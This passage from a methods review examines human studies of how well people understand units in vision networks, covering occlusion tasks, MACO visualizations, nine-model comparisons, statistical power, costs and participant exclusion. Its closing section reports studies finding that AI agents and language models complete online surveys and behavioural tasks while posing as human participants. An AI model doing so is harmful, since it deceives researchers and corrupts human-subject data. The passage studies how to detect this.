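Without references, participants had no information about the unit, but they still did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four simple strategies that might account for this. Each picks a copy by looking only at what the squares cover:

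- Choosing the copy whose square lies further from the centre gave 49%, no better than guessing.
- Choosing the copy whose square hides less of the main object gave 63%. Three of the researchers judged by eye which copy that was. In 58 of the 180 trials there was no clear answer, and the analysis replaced their choices with coin flips.
- Choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky, also gave 63%.
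- Choosing the copy whose square covers the part people are less likely to look at, according to a program that predicts eye movements, gave 61%.

The rule about uniform areas requires no human judgment or knowledge of the unit, yet its score came within four points of that of people who had studied nine reference images. The rule about the main object did even better, reaching 70% when the team took the majority vote of the three researchers. That figure pools three people's judgments, so it isn't directly comparable with individual participants' scores, but it shows that common sense can solve much of the task.

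Participants may have relied on common sense even when they had references. In every condition, their choices agreed more with the eye-movement rule than with the rules about the centre or uniform areas. This doesn't prove that they ignored the references because, according to the paper, the network may have learned to respond to the parts of a picture that people also find important. Someone who understood the unit would then often make the same choice as someone who didn't.

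### Easy and hard trials

Accuracy depended more on the unit than on the kind of reference. It was close to chance or just above for most units, and high for a few. For one of these few, in the eighth module, the references and queries all seem to show something yellow and black. Participants did clearly worse than chance on only one unit, in the second module, whose references and queries have no obvious feature in common.

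The size of the difference between the two copies also mattered. The team measured it relative to the activation of the untouched photograph:

relative difference = (activation of the correct copy − activation of the wrong copy) / activation of the original.

If the unit's activation is 10 for the original photograph and 9 and 4 for the two copies, the relative difference is (9 − 4) / 10 = 0.5. This value varied widely, even though the program always chose the square positions that gave the highest and lowest activations. When the square had little effect wherever it was placed, the participant had to choose between two copies with nearly equal activations.

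As the team expected, people did better when the difference was larger. The rank correlation between accuracy and relative difference was 0.49 for units in the pooling branch, one of the two types of branch tested, and weaker for units in the other. In the pooling branch, it was still 0.43 among participants who had seen no references, so large differences must make trials easier partly for reasons unrelated to understanding the unit. For example, the square that lowers the activation most may tend to cover something conspicuous.

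### What a fixed square cannot show

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size and shape limits how precisely they could cover the part of the image that matters. This limit is serious because precision is what supporters claim for synthetic images. In a close-up of a dog, a square large enough to hide 16% of the image may cover the eye, the forehead and part of the muzzle. A participant who thinks the unit responds to faces will then choose the same copy as one who knows it responds to eyes. Participants can therefore answer correctly with a wrong idea of the cause, as they could in the earlier task, although the idea has to be closer to the truth.

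Hiding part of an image with a square is also a poor test for units that respond to textures. The activation is averaged over all positions, so if grass fills the photograph, hiding one patch lowers the activation about as much as hiding another. Covering things up also tests only some of the causal beliefs a person might hold about a unit. Someone who thinks a unit needs yellow next to black could predict what happens when the yellow turns blue, but the experiment never changed colours, moved parts or added anything.

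The experiment is good evidence against a large causal advantage for one visualization method on 18 units of one network. A finer intervention might still reveal a smaller advantage. Smaller patches, or patches cut to the outline of an object part, would test this more strictly, but they would probably also change the activation less and make the trials harder.

### Testing a newer method with the same task

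Other researchers have since used the task to compare visualization methods. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, a method designed for networks on which the 2017 recipe produces mostly noise. MACO relies on the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, the strength of its contrast, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall.

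The 2017 method adjusts both. On deeper networks, the optimiser then puts far more energy into the fine waves than real photographs contain. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over the ImageNet photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases:

image = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ chosen to maximise the activation.

Here r stands for the magnitudes, φ for the phases, and F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into a picture. Fixing the magnitudes stops the optimiser from filling the image with static, because fine waves are weak in photographs. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Another version adds a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that mattered little in the optimisation.

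The experiment with partly hidden photographs, which Thomas Fel's doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* also reports, analysed answers from 174 of the 191 people recruited online. Each participant was in one of four conditions: references made with the 2017 method, references made with MACO with the mask, references made with MACO without it, or no references. The references were four synthetic images instead of nine. Everyone completed 57 trials, covering 19 units in each of three networks: the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT).

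The analysis compares the odds of a correct answer, which are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of odds | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask against no references | 0.92 | 2.5 | < 0.0001 |
| MACO with mask against no references | 0.69 | 2.0 | < 0.0001 |
| MACO without mask against 2017 method | 0.66 | 1.9 | < 0.0001 |
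| MACO with mask against 2017 method | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.005 |

If people score 60% without references, as they did in 2021, these ratios imply that MACO would raise the score to about 79% without the mask and about 75% with it. The two versions didn't differ significantly.

The 2017 method was not significantly better than no references in the later experiment, but its estimated benefit was close to that in the earlier study. The advantage works out to 0.26 in log-odds in the later experiment, and the rise from 60% to 67% in the earlier study corresponds to about 0.30. The two experiments thus agree that these images help a little, but the later one was less able to distinguish a small benefit from none.

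Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the 2017 method does not, but their statistics support the general ranking of the methods better than this claim about depth. Their chosen statistical model assumes that each method helps by the same amount on all three networks. A version that let the benefit vary fitted almost equally well, so the data hardly favour either assumption. Participants found the ViT harder than both convolutional networks (p < 0.0001), but this comparison includes people who saw no references, so some of the difference may come from the query images.

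The exclusion of participants is also a concern. The team removed 17 people for scoring significantly below chance, which on 57 trials means about 21 correct answers or fewer. If all 191 participants had guessed throughout, only about six would have scored that low, so something must have repeatedly led many of the 17 to the wrong copy. They may have misread the question, but the synthetic images may also have misled some of them, and the experiment should count that failure. An attention check unrelated to the score would have avoided the problem.

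### Why output units are an easier case

The 19 units all came from the output layer, where each unit is trained to respond to a named class such as peacock, broccoli or hot dog. A participant who recognises broccoli in the references can use ordinary knowledge of what it looks like to choose the copy in which it is still visible. The visualization has to convey only the name of the class, and the written word "broccoli" might have worked just as well. The hidden units in the 2021 study had no such names, so participants had to work out from the references whether a unit responded to a texture, a part of an object or a mixture of things for which there may be no word.

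Output units can be easier to predict than hidden units. In a pilot study with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares by the original rule, and participants without any references answered 83% of trials correctly, compared with 60% for the hidden units in 2021. The square that lowered the unit's activation least often landed on the background, which made the right answer obvious. For the main experiment, the team moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object. This made the task harder, but the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

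A method that succeeds on output units may therefore still fail on hidden ones. *Sparks of Explainability* questions using individual units at all and suggests repeating the study with learned directions. Fel and colleagues also warn that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. If a network relies on a fine pattern that is rare in photographs, an accurate picture of that pattern may have to look unnatural, and MACO's fixed magnitudes make such a picture harder to produce. Their experiment had no condition with photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO would have done better than showing people photographs of peacocks and broccoli.

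## Do larger or newer models have units that people understand better?

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave people the forced-choice task with units from nine vision models and found that neither larger models nor larger training datasets made units easier to understand. The two studies that introduced these tasks had used only InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), which was almost ten years old by 2023, and vision models had since become much larger and more accurate. David Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection (2017) was an earlier method for comparing networks. It counted how many units matched concepts that people had labelled in a set of images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* points out that this method can't recognise a unit whose meaning isn't among the labelled concepts.

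### Why scale might have helped

Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesised that scale would help, for two reasons. One comes from comparing the mistakes that people and networks make. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested both on 17 datasets of distorted images. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy. Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images, so the team also compared responses image by image. Networks still differed from people on this measure, though the gap was narrowing in at least some cases for models trained on large datasets. Perhaps these models decide more like people because they rely on more similar features. If so, people should find those features easier to recognise.

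The other reason people might understand units in larger models better is superposition, where features are spread over shared units. A larger network could give more features their own unit, and the images that activate such a unit would be less ambiguous.

Neither argument is conclusive. A person and a network may both fail on a badly blurred photograph because the blur removed the information, even if they rely on quite different cues in sharp photographs. The superposition argument depends on the number of features growing more slowly than the number of units, but a larger network might use its extra units to store rarer features, with as many features per unit as before.

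### The nine models

ResNet-50 is at the centre of the study. It is a convolutional network with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Three of the other models are variants of it:

- **WideResNet-50** has more channels per layer.
- **Robust ResNet-50** had adversarial training, in which the training program makes small changes to each image to provoke a mistake and the network learns to answer correctly anyway.
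- **CLIP ResNet-50** learned to match images with their captions.

The remaining models are GoogLeNet, the very deep convolutional network DenseNet-201, the vision transformer ViT-B, a CLIP version of ViT-B, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022. Zimmermann and colleagues arranged them into four comparisons.

| Comparison | Models | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) up to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) | Architecture |
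| Architecture | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201; ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B | Often size |
| Training data (about 1 million or 400 million images) | ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50; ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B | Training task |
| Adversarial training | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 | Nothing intended |

The team sampled 84 units from each model. For most of the convolutional networks, they drew these from convolution layers, normalization layers (which rescale the values passing through them) and the outputs of skip-connection blocks. They left out the first convolution layers because people can inspect their filters directly. For GoogLeNet, they used only the last layers of each module, as earlier studies had done.

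These choices may have favoured GoogLeNet a little. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later scored units with a program and found slightly lower scores for normalization layers than for convolution layers. If people would agree with the program, the choice of layers somewhat lowered the other convolutional networks' scores.

For each model and kind of reference image, 63 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each completed 40 trials, all of the easy kind with extreme query images.

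### Scores of about 80% for every model

With natural exemplars as references, all nine models scored about 80%. The paper shows the averages only in a chart, but *Capability ≠ Interpretability* quotes 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B. This small gap is hard to interpret because, in a control experiment in the same paper, people could guess correctly more often for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine models, and most of the 36 pairs didn't differ significantly in interpretability. They used the Conover test, which compares models by the ranks of their units' scores, with Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, if all nine models were equally interpretable, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would make about two pairs seem to differ by chance. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be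 below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. Once a p-value fails, that pair and all the remaining pairs count as not significant.

The team also plotted the interpretability scores against ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. They found no relation between the two when the references were photographs, but more accurate models tended to have lower scores when the references were synthetic.

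That decline may have little to do with accuracy. GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50 did well with synthetic images, but researchers had developed the visualization method on GoogLeNet and expected Robust ResNet-50's adversarial training to improve its images. GoogLeNet is also one of the less accurate models, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. With only seven models in the plot, these two could produce much of the slope.

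The team ranked the models by how closely their decisions resembled human ones, using the benchmark from the 2021 work on distorted images. The more human-like models did not have higher interpretability scores. So even if training on more data makes a network's decisions more human-like, the study found no sign that this resemblance makes its units easier to understand.

### Photographs were better in all seven models tested with both

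People did better with photographs than with synthetic images in all seven convolutional networks, so the advantage found earlier was not peculiar to GoogLeNet. The team did not test synthetic images for the two transformers because it could find no sound way to make them. Fel and colleagues later included a transformer in their experiment with partly hidden photographs, but they tested only output units, so their experiment doesn't provide the missing comparison.

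For every model, people also reported higher confidence in their answers with photographs than with synthetic images. With photographs, people were right more often when they were very confident than when they were not for almost all models, but with synthetic images this was true of two models at most. So people who rely on synthetic images make more mistakes and are worse at telling when they are making them.

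A change to the model clearly helped in only one case, Robust ResNet-50. Adversarial training removes many of the static-like patterns that gradient ascent otherwise finds, so the synthetic images should be cleaner. With synthetic images, people scored significantly higher on Robust ResNet-50 than on every other model except GoogLeNet, and the improvement over ResNet-50 was substantial.

Photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images for Robust ResNet-50, and Zimmermann and colleagues report no comparable gain when photographs were the references. Adversarial training therefore seems to have improved the synthetic images, with little sign that it made the units themselves easier to understand. The paper's conclusion that no training scheme improves interpretability holds for photographs, but the gain with synthetic images is an exception.

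### Easy units and hard units

The models have similar average scores, but units within one model differ considerably. The team looked for patterns in these differences using two sets of rank correlations, shown in the table. The first is between a layer's depth and the average score of its units with photographs. The second is between a unit's score with photographs and its score with synthetic images. The table gives p-values only for significant correlations.

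| Model | Layer depth and score | Photographs and synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | 0.37 (p < 0.001) |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 0.27 (p < 0.05) |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39 (p < 0.01) | 0.11 |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 | 0.46 (p < 0.001) |
| ViT-B | 0.26 | not tested |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.64 (p < 0.001) | not tested |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 | 0.31 (p < 0.01) |

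Depth made a significant difference only in the two CLIP models, where later layers were easier to understand than early ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable and early layers less so. If they are right, dataset size does affect interpretability, but the effect doesn't show in the model averages because the two changes cancel out.

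The CLIP models differ from their counterparts in both their training task and the number of images they saw, so learning from captions, rather than seeing more images, might explain the pattern. The p-values show only that each CLIP correlation differs from zero, not that 0.39 for CLIP ResNet-50 differs from 0.16 for ResNet-50. The difference between the transformers, 0.64 versus 0.26, is larger and in the same direction.

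The second set of correlations is positive for every model but mostly weak. People may understand a unit well from photographs but poorly from synthetic images, or the reverse. With 84 units per model, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the differences between models deserve little weight. The general weakness of the correlations matters more, because it means that a finding about one kind of reference image may not carry over to another. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that a different explanation method might lead to different conclusions about the models.

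They also tested two guesses about what makes a unit easy to understand. One was that people spot a feature more easily when the unit responds at one place in the image than when its response is spread out. They measured how concentrated the response was by the local contrast in the unit's grid of activations. The rank correlations between this contrast and the interpretability score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, depending on the model.

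The other guess was that units that seldom respond are easier to understand, because they may respond to one very specific thing. The team measured this by the share of positions where the unit's value was zero or negative, and by the share of images where it was zero or negative at every position. Neither measure was useful for predicting the score.

### The released responses

Zimmermann and colleagues published the answers as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), or IMI, so that others could look for better predictors. For each answer, it records the participant's choice, their confidence and the time they took. It also includes the query and reference images, so researchers can reconstruct what participants saw.

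The dataset covers 767 units and, according to the paper, contains more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the team's quality checks. The first public version, from July 2023, has more than 120,000 answers, of which more than 69,000 passed. The rejected answers are in a separate file, mainly useful for developing and debugging analyses.

IMI was the first dataset of human interpretability measurements to cover several models and several explanation methods. The team hoped researchers would use it to build a program that predicts how well people understand a unit, and eventually to train models with more understandable units. They deliberately didn't divide the data into fixed training and test sets, because a predictor meant for new models must be tested on unseen models, while one meant for a single model needs testing only on unseen units from that model.

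In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), David Klindt and colleagues checked a simple measure of image similarity against the human answers in the data and found that the two agreed for the early layers of ResNet-50.

### No relevant difference, or a decline?

Zimmermann and colleagues describe their main result in two ways that are in tension. In the introduction, they write that they found "no practically relevant differences" between any of the models. In the results, they write that ConvNeXt and ViT perform worse than GoogLeNet, and in the abstract they raise the possibility of a regression, "with modern models sacrificing interpretability for accuracy". On their project page, they write both that none of the design choices has a significant effect and that GoogLeNet is more interpretable than "eight state-of-the-art vision models".

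The two descriptions are compatible if newer models are slightly worse. When planning the study, the team set a demanding threshold of ten percentage points for a practically relevant difference between two models. After correcting for guessing, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% means that people know the answer in 70% of trials instead of 60%. Many readers would care about this five-point difference, although it is only half the team's threshold.

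The human data give only weak support for a decline in interpretability. Few pairs of models differ significantly, and if all nine were equally interpretable, the oldest, GoogLeNet, would still rank first one time in nine. The choice of layers may also have favored GoogLeNet, and so may the use, with synthetic images, of a method designed around it. Nor did the team find that more accurate models score lower with photographs, as they should if newer models had given up interpretability for accuracy.

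"Newer" is also a loose description of the other eight models, because ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 date from 2015 to 2017 and were no longer state of the art in 2023. The evidence for the claim about recent designs comes from ConvNeXt-B and the transformers, or from ConvNeXt-B alone when the images are synthetic.

Later comparisons that used programs instead of people give more support to a decline, though not consistently. In the 2024 study by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, GoogLeNet ranked first among 835 models, and scores tended to fall as accuracy rose. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used different measures and also found that transformers usually did worse. But so did the smaller, less accurate convolutional networks, the opposite of what one would expect if higher accuracy reduced interpretability.

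In the experiment, people understood the sampled units about equally well in all nine models when they saw photographs. The newer models showed no sign of a large improvement.

### What nine models can rule out

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. In a pilot experiment, scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If that holds for the 84 units sampled from each model, the difference between two model averages has a 95% margin of error of about

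1.96 × √(15²/84 + 15²/84) ≈ 4.5 percentage points.

Holm's correction raises the threshold, so the most different of the 36 pairs would have to be about seven points apart to count as significant. These figures are rough because the Conover test works with ranks. The study would probably have detected a ten-point difference between two models, but it could easily have missed an improvement or decline of three or four points.

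Each comparison also includes few models. Almost every step along the 13-fold range in model size also changes the architecture, so a design that is harder to understand could cancel out an improvement due to size. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 come closest to isolating the effect of size, because they share a design and differ mainly in width. They are also the most relevant pair for the superposition argument, which predicts that extra channels should make each channel less ambiguous. The team reports no benefit from the extra width, but this is only one pair of networks. The program in the 2024 study gave higher scores to wider layers, which offers some support for the argument.

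The study compares training data using two pairs of models, and in both pairs the training task changes along with the number of images. If captions made units harder to understand and more images made them easier, the effects could cancel out and the study would show no difference. The study therefore shows that CLIP training on 400 million images did not produce a large average improvement over ordinary training on ImageNet. It does not show what effect 400 million images would have if the training task stayed the same. The comparison for adversarial training is cleaner, but it uses only one pair.

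The study also tests only single units, as the team acknowledges. A larger network might represent features more cleanly along directions that combine many units, but people who saw explanations of one unit at a time would not notice this.

Finally, the models were small even for 2023. That year, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues described a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B. Zimmermann and colleagues left it out because its weights were not public, and thought that testing more models was unlikely to change the results drastically. Their data give limited support for that view, because the step from ConvNeXt-B to the 22-billion-parameter model is much larger than the whole range they tested. If superposition declines only once a network has more units than it needs, a range of small models might show no trend.

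Later experiments with people have extended the comparison to newer training methods but not to much larger models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested the foundation models DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, all in the same "base" size class as the ViT-B from 2023. It found their features less interpretable than those of an ordinary classifier of that size.

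## How noisy and how expensive are the human judgments?

Answers vary between people and between sets of images, so every interpretability score has a margin of error. Collecting more answers reduces that margin but costs more money. Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine models using 84 units per model and 30 answers per unit. These sample sizes determine which differences the study could detect.

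### Choosing the size of the 2023 study

In a pilot experiment, the lead authors and other lab members did trials for GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50. The same people judged both models, so differences between groups of participants could not explain a difference in scores. The average scores were ten percentage points apart, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standardised effect size (Cohen's d), which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, was therefore about 0.67.

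The team considered a ten-point difference practically relevant and planned the study to detect it. They based this threshold on the result of a small pilot. The paper doesn't argue separately that a smaller difference would be unimportant to someone trying to understand a network.

The team then chose the number of units with a power analysis, which calculates how much data a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They wanted a 95% chance of detecting the effect at a significance level of 0.01, which allows five tests with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. This required at least 86 units per model.

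They accepted a standard error of 0.1 in each unit's score and chose to collect 30 answers per unit. This is slightly more than they needed, because 25 independent answers would be enough even for a unit with a score of 50%, where the error is largest. They also worried that people would lose focus or click at random in a task of 100 trials or more, so each participant did 40 real trials. With 86 units, they would have needed 86 × 30 / 40 = 64.5 participants. They reduced the number of units to 84, which requires exactly 63.

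The finished study compared 36 pairs of models instead of five, which requires a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. If scores vary as much as they did in the pilot, the chance of detecting a ten-point difference falls from 95% to roughly 85% at the correction's strictest step. Crowd workers probably also give noisier answers than the people who designed the experiment, which would lower that chance further.

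### The error in one unit's score

If people answer a unit's trials correctly with probability p, and the n answers are independent, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a unit with 24 correct answers out of 30, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073, or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so people may find the unit fairly hard or may nearly always get it right. Two such units have to differ by about 20 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The scores can separate very easy units from very hard ones but can't rank the many units in between.

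The real error is probably larger, because the 30 answers are not fully independent. They come from ten trials with three people each. If one trial has an odd query photograph, it may mislead all three people, and their three mistakes then reflect one unlucky choice of image. The usual correction is

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of people per trial and ρ is the correlation between their answers. If ρ were 0.2, the 30 answers would be worth about 21 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 9 points. If all three people always gave the same answer, it would be about 13 points. Thirty different trials with one person each would avoid the problem, but the sampling rule would then have to use photographs further from the extremes of the ranking.

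Noise in the unit scores also weakens any correlation calculated from them. In the 2023 study, units' scores with photographs correlated only weakly with their scores with synthetic images (0.11 to 0.46). If the scores had the same spread as in the pilot, sampling error accounts for at least a quarter of their variance, and even a perfect relation would appear as a correlation of only about 0.7. The measured correlations are well below that, so noise explains some of their weakness but probably not all of it.

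### The error in a model's average

A model's average score is much more precise than the score of any one unit, because the errors of 84 units largely cancel out. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the average has a standard error of 15 / √84 ≈ 1.6 points, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The study is therefore much better suited to comparing models than comparing units.

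Most of the remaining error comes from the choice of units. Doubling the answers to 60 per unit would reduce the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.5 points, while doubling the number of units would cost the same and reduce it to about 1.2. Spreading the original 2,520 answers over 2,520 units would reduce it to about 0.8 points, but no single unit would have a usable score.

These calculations leave out differences between participants. Each model had a different group of 63 people, because nobody could take part twice. If individual ability has a standard deviation of, say, ten points, the average ability of a group of 63 has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. One model could therefore score slightly higher than another because its participants were better at the task.

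### More units or more answers per unit?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes a pilot on the same trade-off. The team collected human judgments on 80 units of DINOv2, a foundation model, and used the average score of 0.5555 as the reference. They then drew smaller samples from the data, 200 times for each design, to see how much a cheaper experiment's result would have differed from that reference.

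| Design | Mean of the 200 estimates | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units, all answers | 0.5586 | 0.0291 |
| 30 units, all answers | 0.5541 | 0.0142 |
| 60 units, all answers | 0.5552 | 0.0057 |
| 80 units, one image, one answer | 0.5475 | 0.0376 |
| 80 units, one image, three answers | 0.5484 | 0.0278 |
| 80 units, ten images, one answer each | 0.5509 | 0.0083 |

The paper concludes that money is better spent on testing more units than on testing each unit more often. Its evidence is that 30 units gave a more stable average than three answers on a single image. But these designs don't cost the same. If the full data had three answers for each of ten images per unit, as the designs suggest, the first design uses about 900 answers and the second uses 240.

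A fairer comparison is between 30 units with all their answers (about 900 in total) and 80 units with ten answers each (about 800). The standard deviation is 0.0142 with 30 units and 0.0083 with 80, so using more units gave a more stable average with slightly fewer answers. This supports the paper's conclusion better than its own example does.

The figures are still too optimistic about how well a small sample represents the whole model. Sixty units are most of the 80, so their average can hardly be far from the reference. When n units come from a set of N without repeats, the standard deviation of their average is

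(s / √n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1)),

where s is the standard deviation between units. The results for 10 and 30 units both fit s ≈ 0.098. For a model with thousands of units the second factor is close to 1, so 60 units would leave an error of about 0.013, more than twice the value in the table. The reference itself has an error of about 0.011. With this taken into account, 80 units with ten answers each still do better than 30 units with all their answers, but the errors are closer, at roughly 0.014 and 0.018.

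The pilot also covers only one model, with an average score of about 0.56. If chance is 0.5, people did barely better than guessing. Units might differ more in a model that people understand better, which would make testing many units even more important. The main experiment spread 1,677 trials per model over 545 to 1,305 learned directions. This is suitable for comparing models, but it can't reliably identify the easiest directions.

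### Do people agree with each other?

In their 2021 experiment with partly hidden photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means two people always make the same choice, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. When both options are equally popular, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.4 means they made the same choice in 70% of trials.

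The average kappas went up to 0.40, and the highest were between people and the program that predicts eye movements, rather than between two people. This can happen because the program makes the same choice every time, while people are inconsistent. Suppose everyone follows the same rule in 70% of trials and does the opposite in the rest. Each person then has a kappa of 0.4 with the rule, but two people have a kappa of only 0.16 with each other. Participants who agree little may therefore still share a strategy that they apply unreliably.

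People who saw natural photographs agreed with each other more than people who saw only synthetic images. The team suggests that people are more used to photographs and so pick up the same information from them. If so, a score for synthetic images averages over more varied interpretations of the same pictures.

### Does confidence help to identify the guesses?

In the 2023 study, people's confidence was a useful guide to whether their answers were correct only with photographs. Researchers could therefore give less weight to low-confidence answers about photographs, but this would do little to improve the scores with synthetic images.

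Average confidence is also a poor guide to which model people understand best. In the main experiment of *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants described learned directions in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68, but DINOv2 had the lowest score of the six models when participants had to point to where a feature appeared in a new image. Six models are too few to establish whether confidence and understanding are generally unrelated.

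### From the laboratory to the internet

Before their 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the laboratory task online with nine of its units and 130 participants for each kind of reference image. They chose 130 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one found in the laboratory.

The advantage of photographs over synthetic images, in percentage points, was 2.1 times as large online as in the laboratory. Online participants scored 8 points lower with photographs and 17 points lower with synthetic images than participants in the first laboratory experiment, which covered more units. They also responded faster to synthetic images than the laboratory participants did, and they seemed more confident. They may have put less effort into the harder images, which would exaggerate the gap. The replication therefore supports the ranking of the two kinds of image,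 but not a direct comparison between online and laboratory scores.

### Who gets excluded?

The 2023 study admitted only Mechanical Turk workers from six English-speaking countries who had at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. Even so, the team rejected a participant's answers if the person

- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials;
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions;
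- got more than one of the five catch trials wrong;
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500;
- chose the query in the same position, upper or lower, in more than 90% of trials.

A participant who clicks at random has about a 19% chance of getting at least four of five catch trials right. In the 2021 study, which required only two out of three, the chance was 50%. The practice trials make it much harder for random clickers to get through, but no rule reliably detects a participant who starts carefully and loses interest halfway.

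The team collected 133,310 answers and kept 76,000, so it rejected 43%. That rate overstates the amount of careless work because it includes 10,570 answers rejected only for repeat participation. Technical problems had let some people take part more than once, and practice might have improved their performance. Without these answers, the rejection rate is 38%, which is still high for workers with such good records.

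*Capability ≠ Interpretability* lost far fewer participants. It recruited about 440 people through Prolific, another website for paid studies, and kept 377 (86%), even though it required correct answers on all four catch trials. The studies used different tasks and rules, so the platform is only one possible reason for the difference.

Screening also affects what the score measures. People who fail the practice trials may be careless or may find the task difficult. After both groups are removed, the score estimates how well attentive people who can do the task understand a unit, which may be higher than the average for the general public.

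### What the answers cost

Each participant in the 2023 study received 2.79 dollars for a task of 40 real trials, based on an hourly rate of 15 dollars. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in the same way would cost around 25,000 dollars. The pay alone comes to much less:

7,000 units × 30 answers / 40 answers per task = 5,250 tasks

5,250 tasks × 2.79 dollars ≈ 14,600 dollars.

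Platform fees explain part of the gap. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, the platform charged 20% on top of the pay, and another 20% for tasks that ten or more people could do. That raises the total to between $17,600 and $20,500. Rejected answers can explain the rest, because the team paid every worker, including those who failed the checks. The paper doesn't include its calculation, but a 20% fee and a rejection rate of about 30% would give $25,000.

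The study's spending suggests that even this estimate is too low. The team paid about 12,000 dollars in total, or 16 cents for each answer it kept. At that rate, the 210,000 answers for GoogLeNet would cost about 33,000 dollars. The electricity for computing the images cost only about 300 dollars.

Measuring a model's average score is much cheaper. At the same rate, testing 84 units costs about 400 dollars for one kind of reference image. The main experiment on foundation models cost even less per model. Paying 440 people 2.95 dollars each came to about 1,300 dollars before fees, and this covered six models and two tasks. The cost becomes prohibitive only when researchers want a reliable score for every unit, or want to test a network repeatedly during training to make its units easier to understand. This cost is the main reason to try replacing the participants with programs.

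### Are the participants still people?

Online participants have used language models to write their answers since at least 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so in a text-summarising task. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a survey about drones with 250 participants, in which the rate of suspected use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not confirm their suspicions. They counted only written answers, including ones that participants might only have polished with a language model.

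AI agents, which can use a web browser to complete a whole study unaided, are a more direct threat to image-choice tasks. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their check flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and those flagged behaved more like older bots than like language models. Differences in quality between human participants on different kinds of platform mattered several times as much. Gordon works for Prolific, which supplied the detection tool. In a test reported by Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people.

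Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used different tests and found higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The true share of agents is therefore uncertain, though both studies found large differences between platforms.

Neither study measured how often AI agents take part in image-choice experiments. The closest evidence comes from a dispute about behavioural tasks. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (2026), Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues suspected bots in one of their own Prolific datasets because the response times showed unusual patterns. Andrey Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that such patterns don't imply bots. The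 original team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), but presented videos of bots completing three typical behavioural tasks. They had made the bots only by prompting a language model. Agents can therefore probably complete an image-choice experiment, but nobody has shown that this is common.

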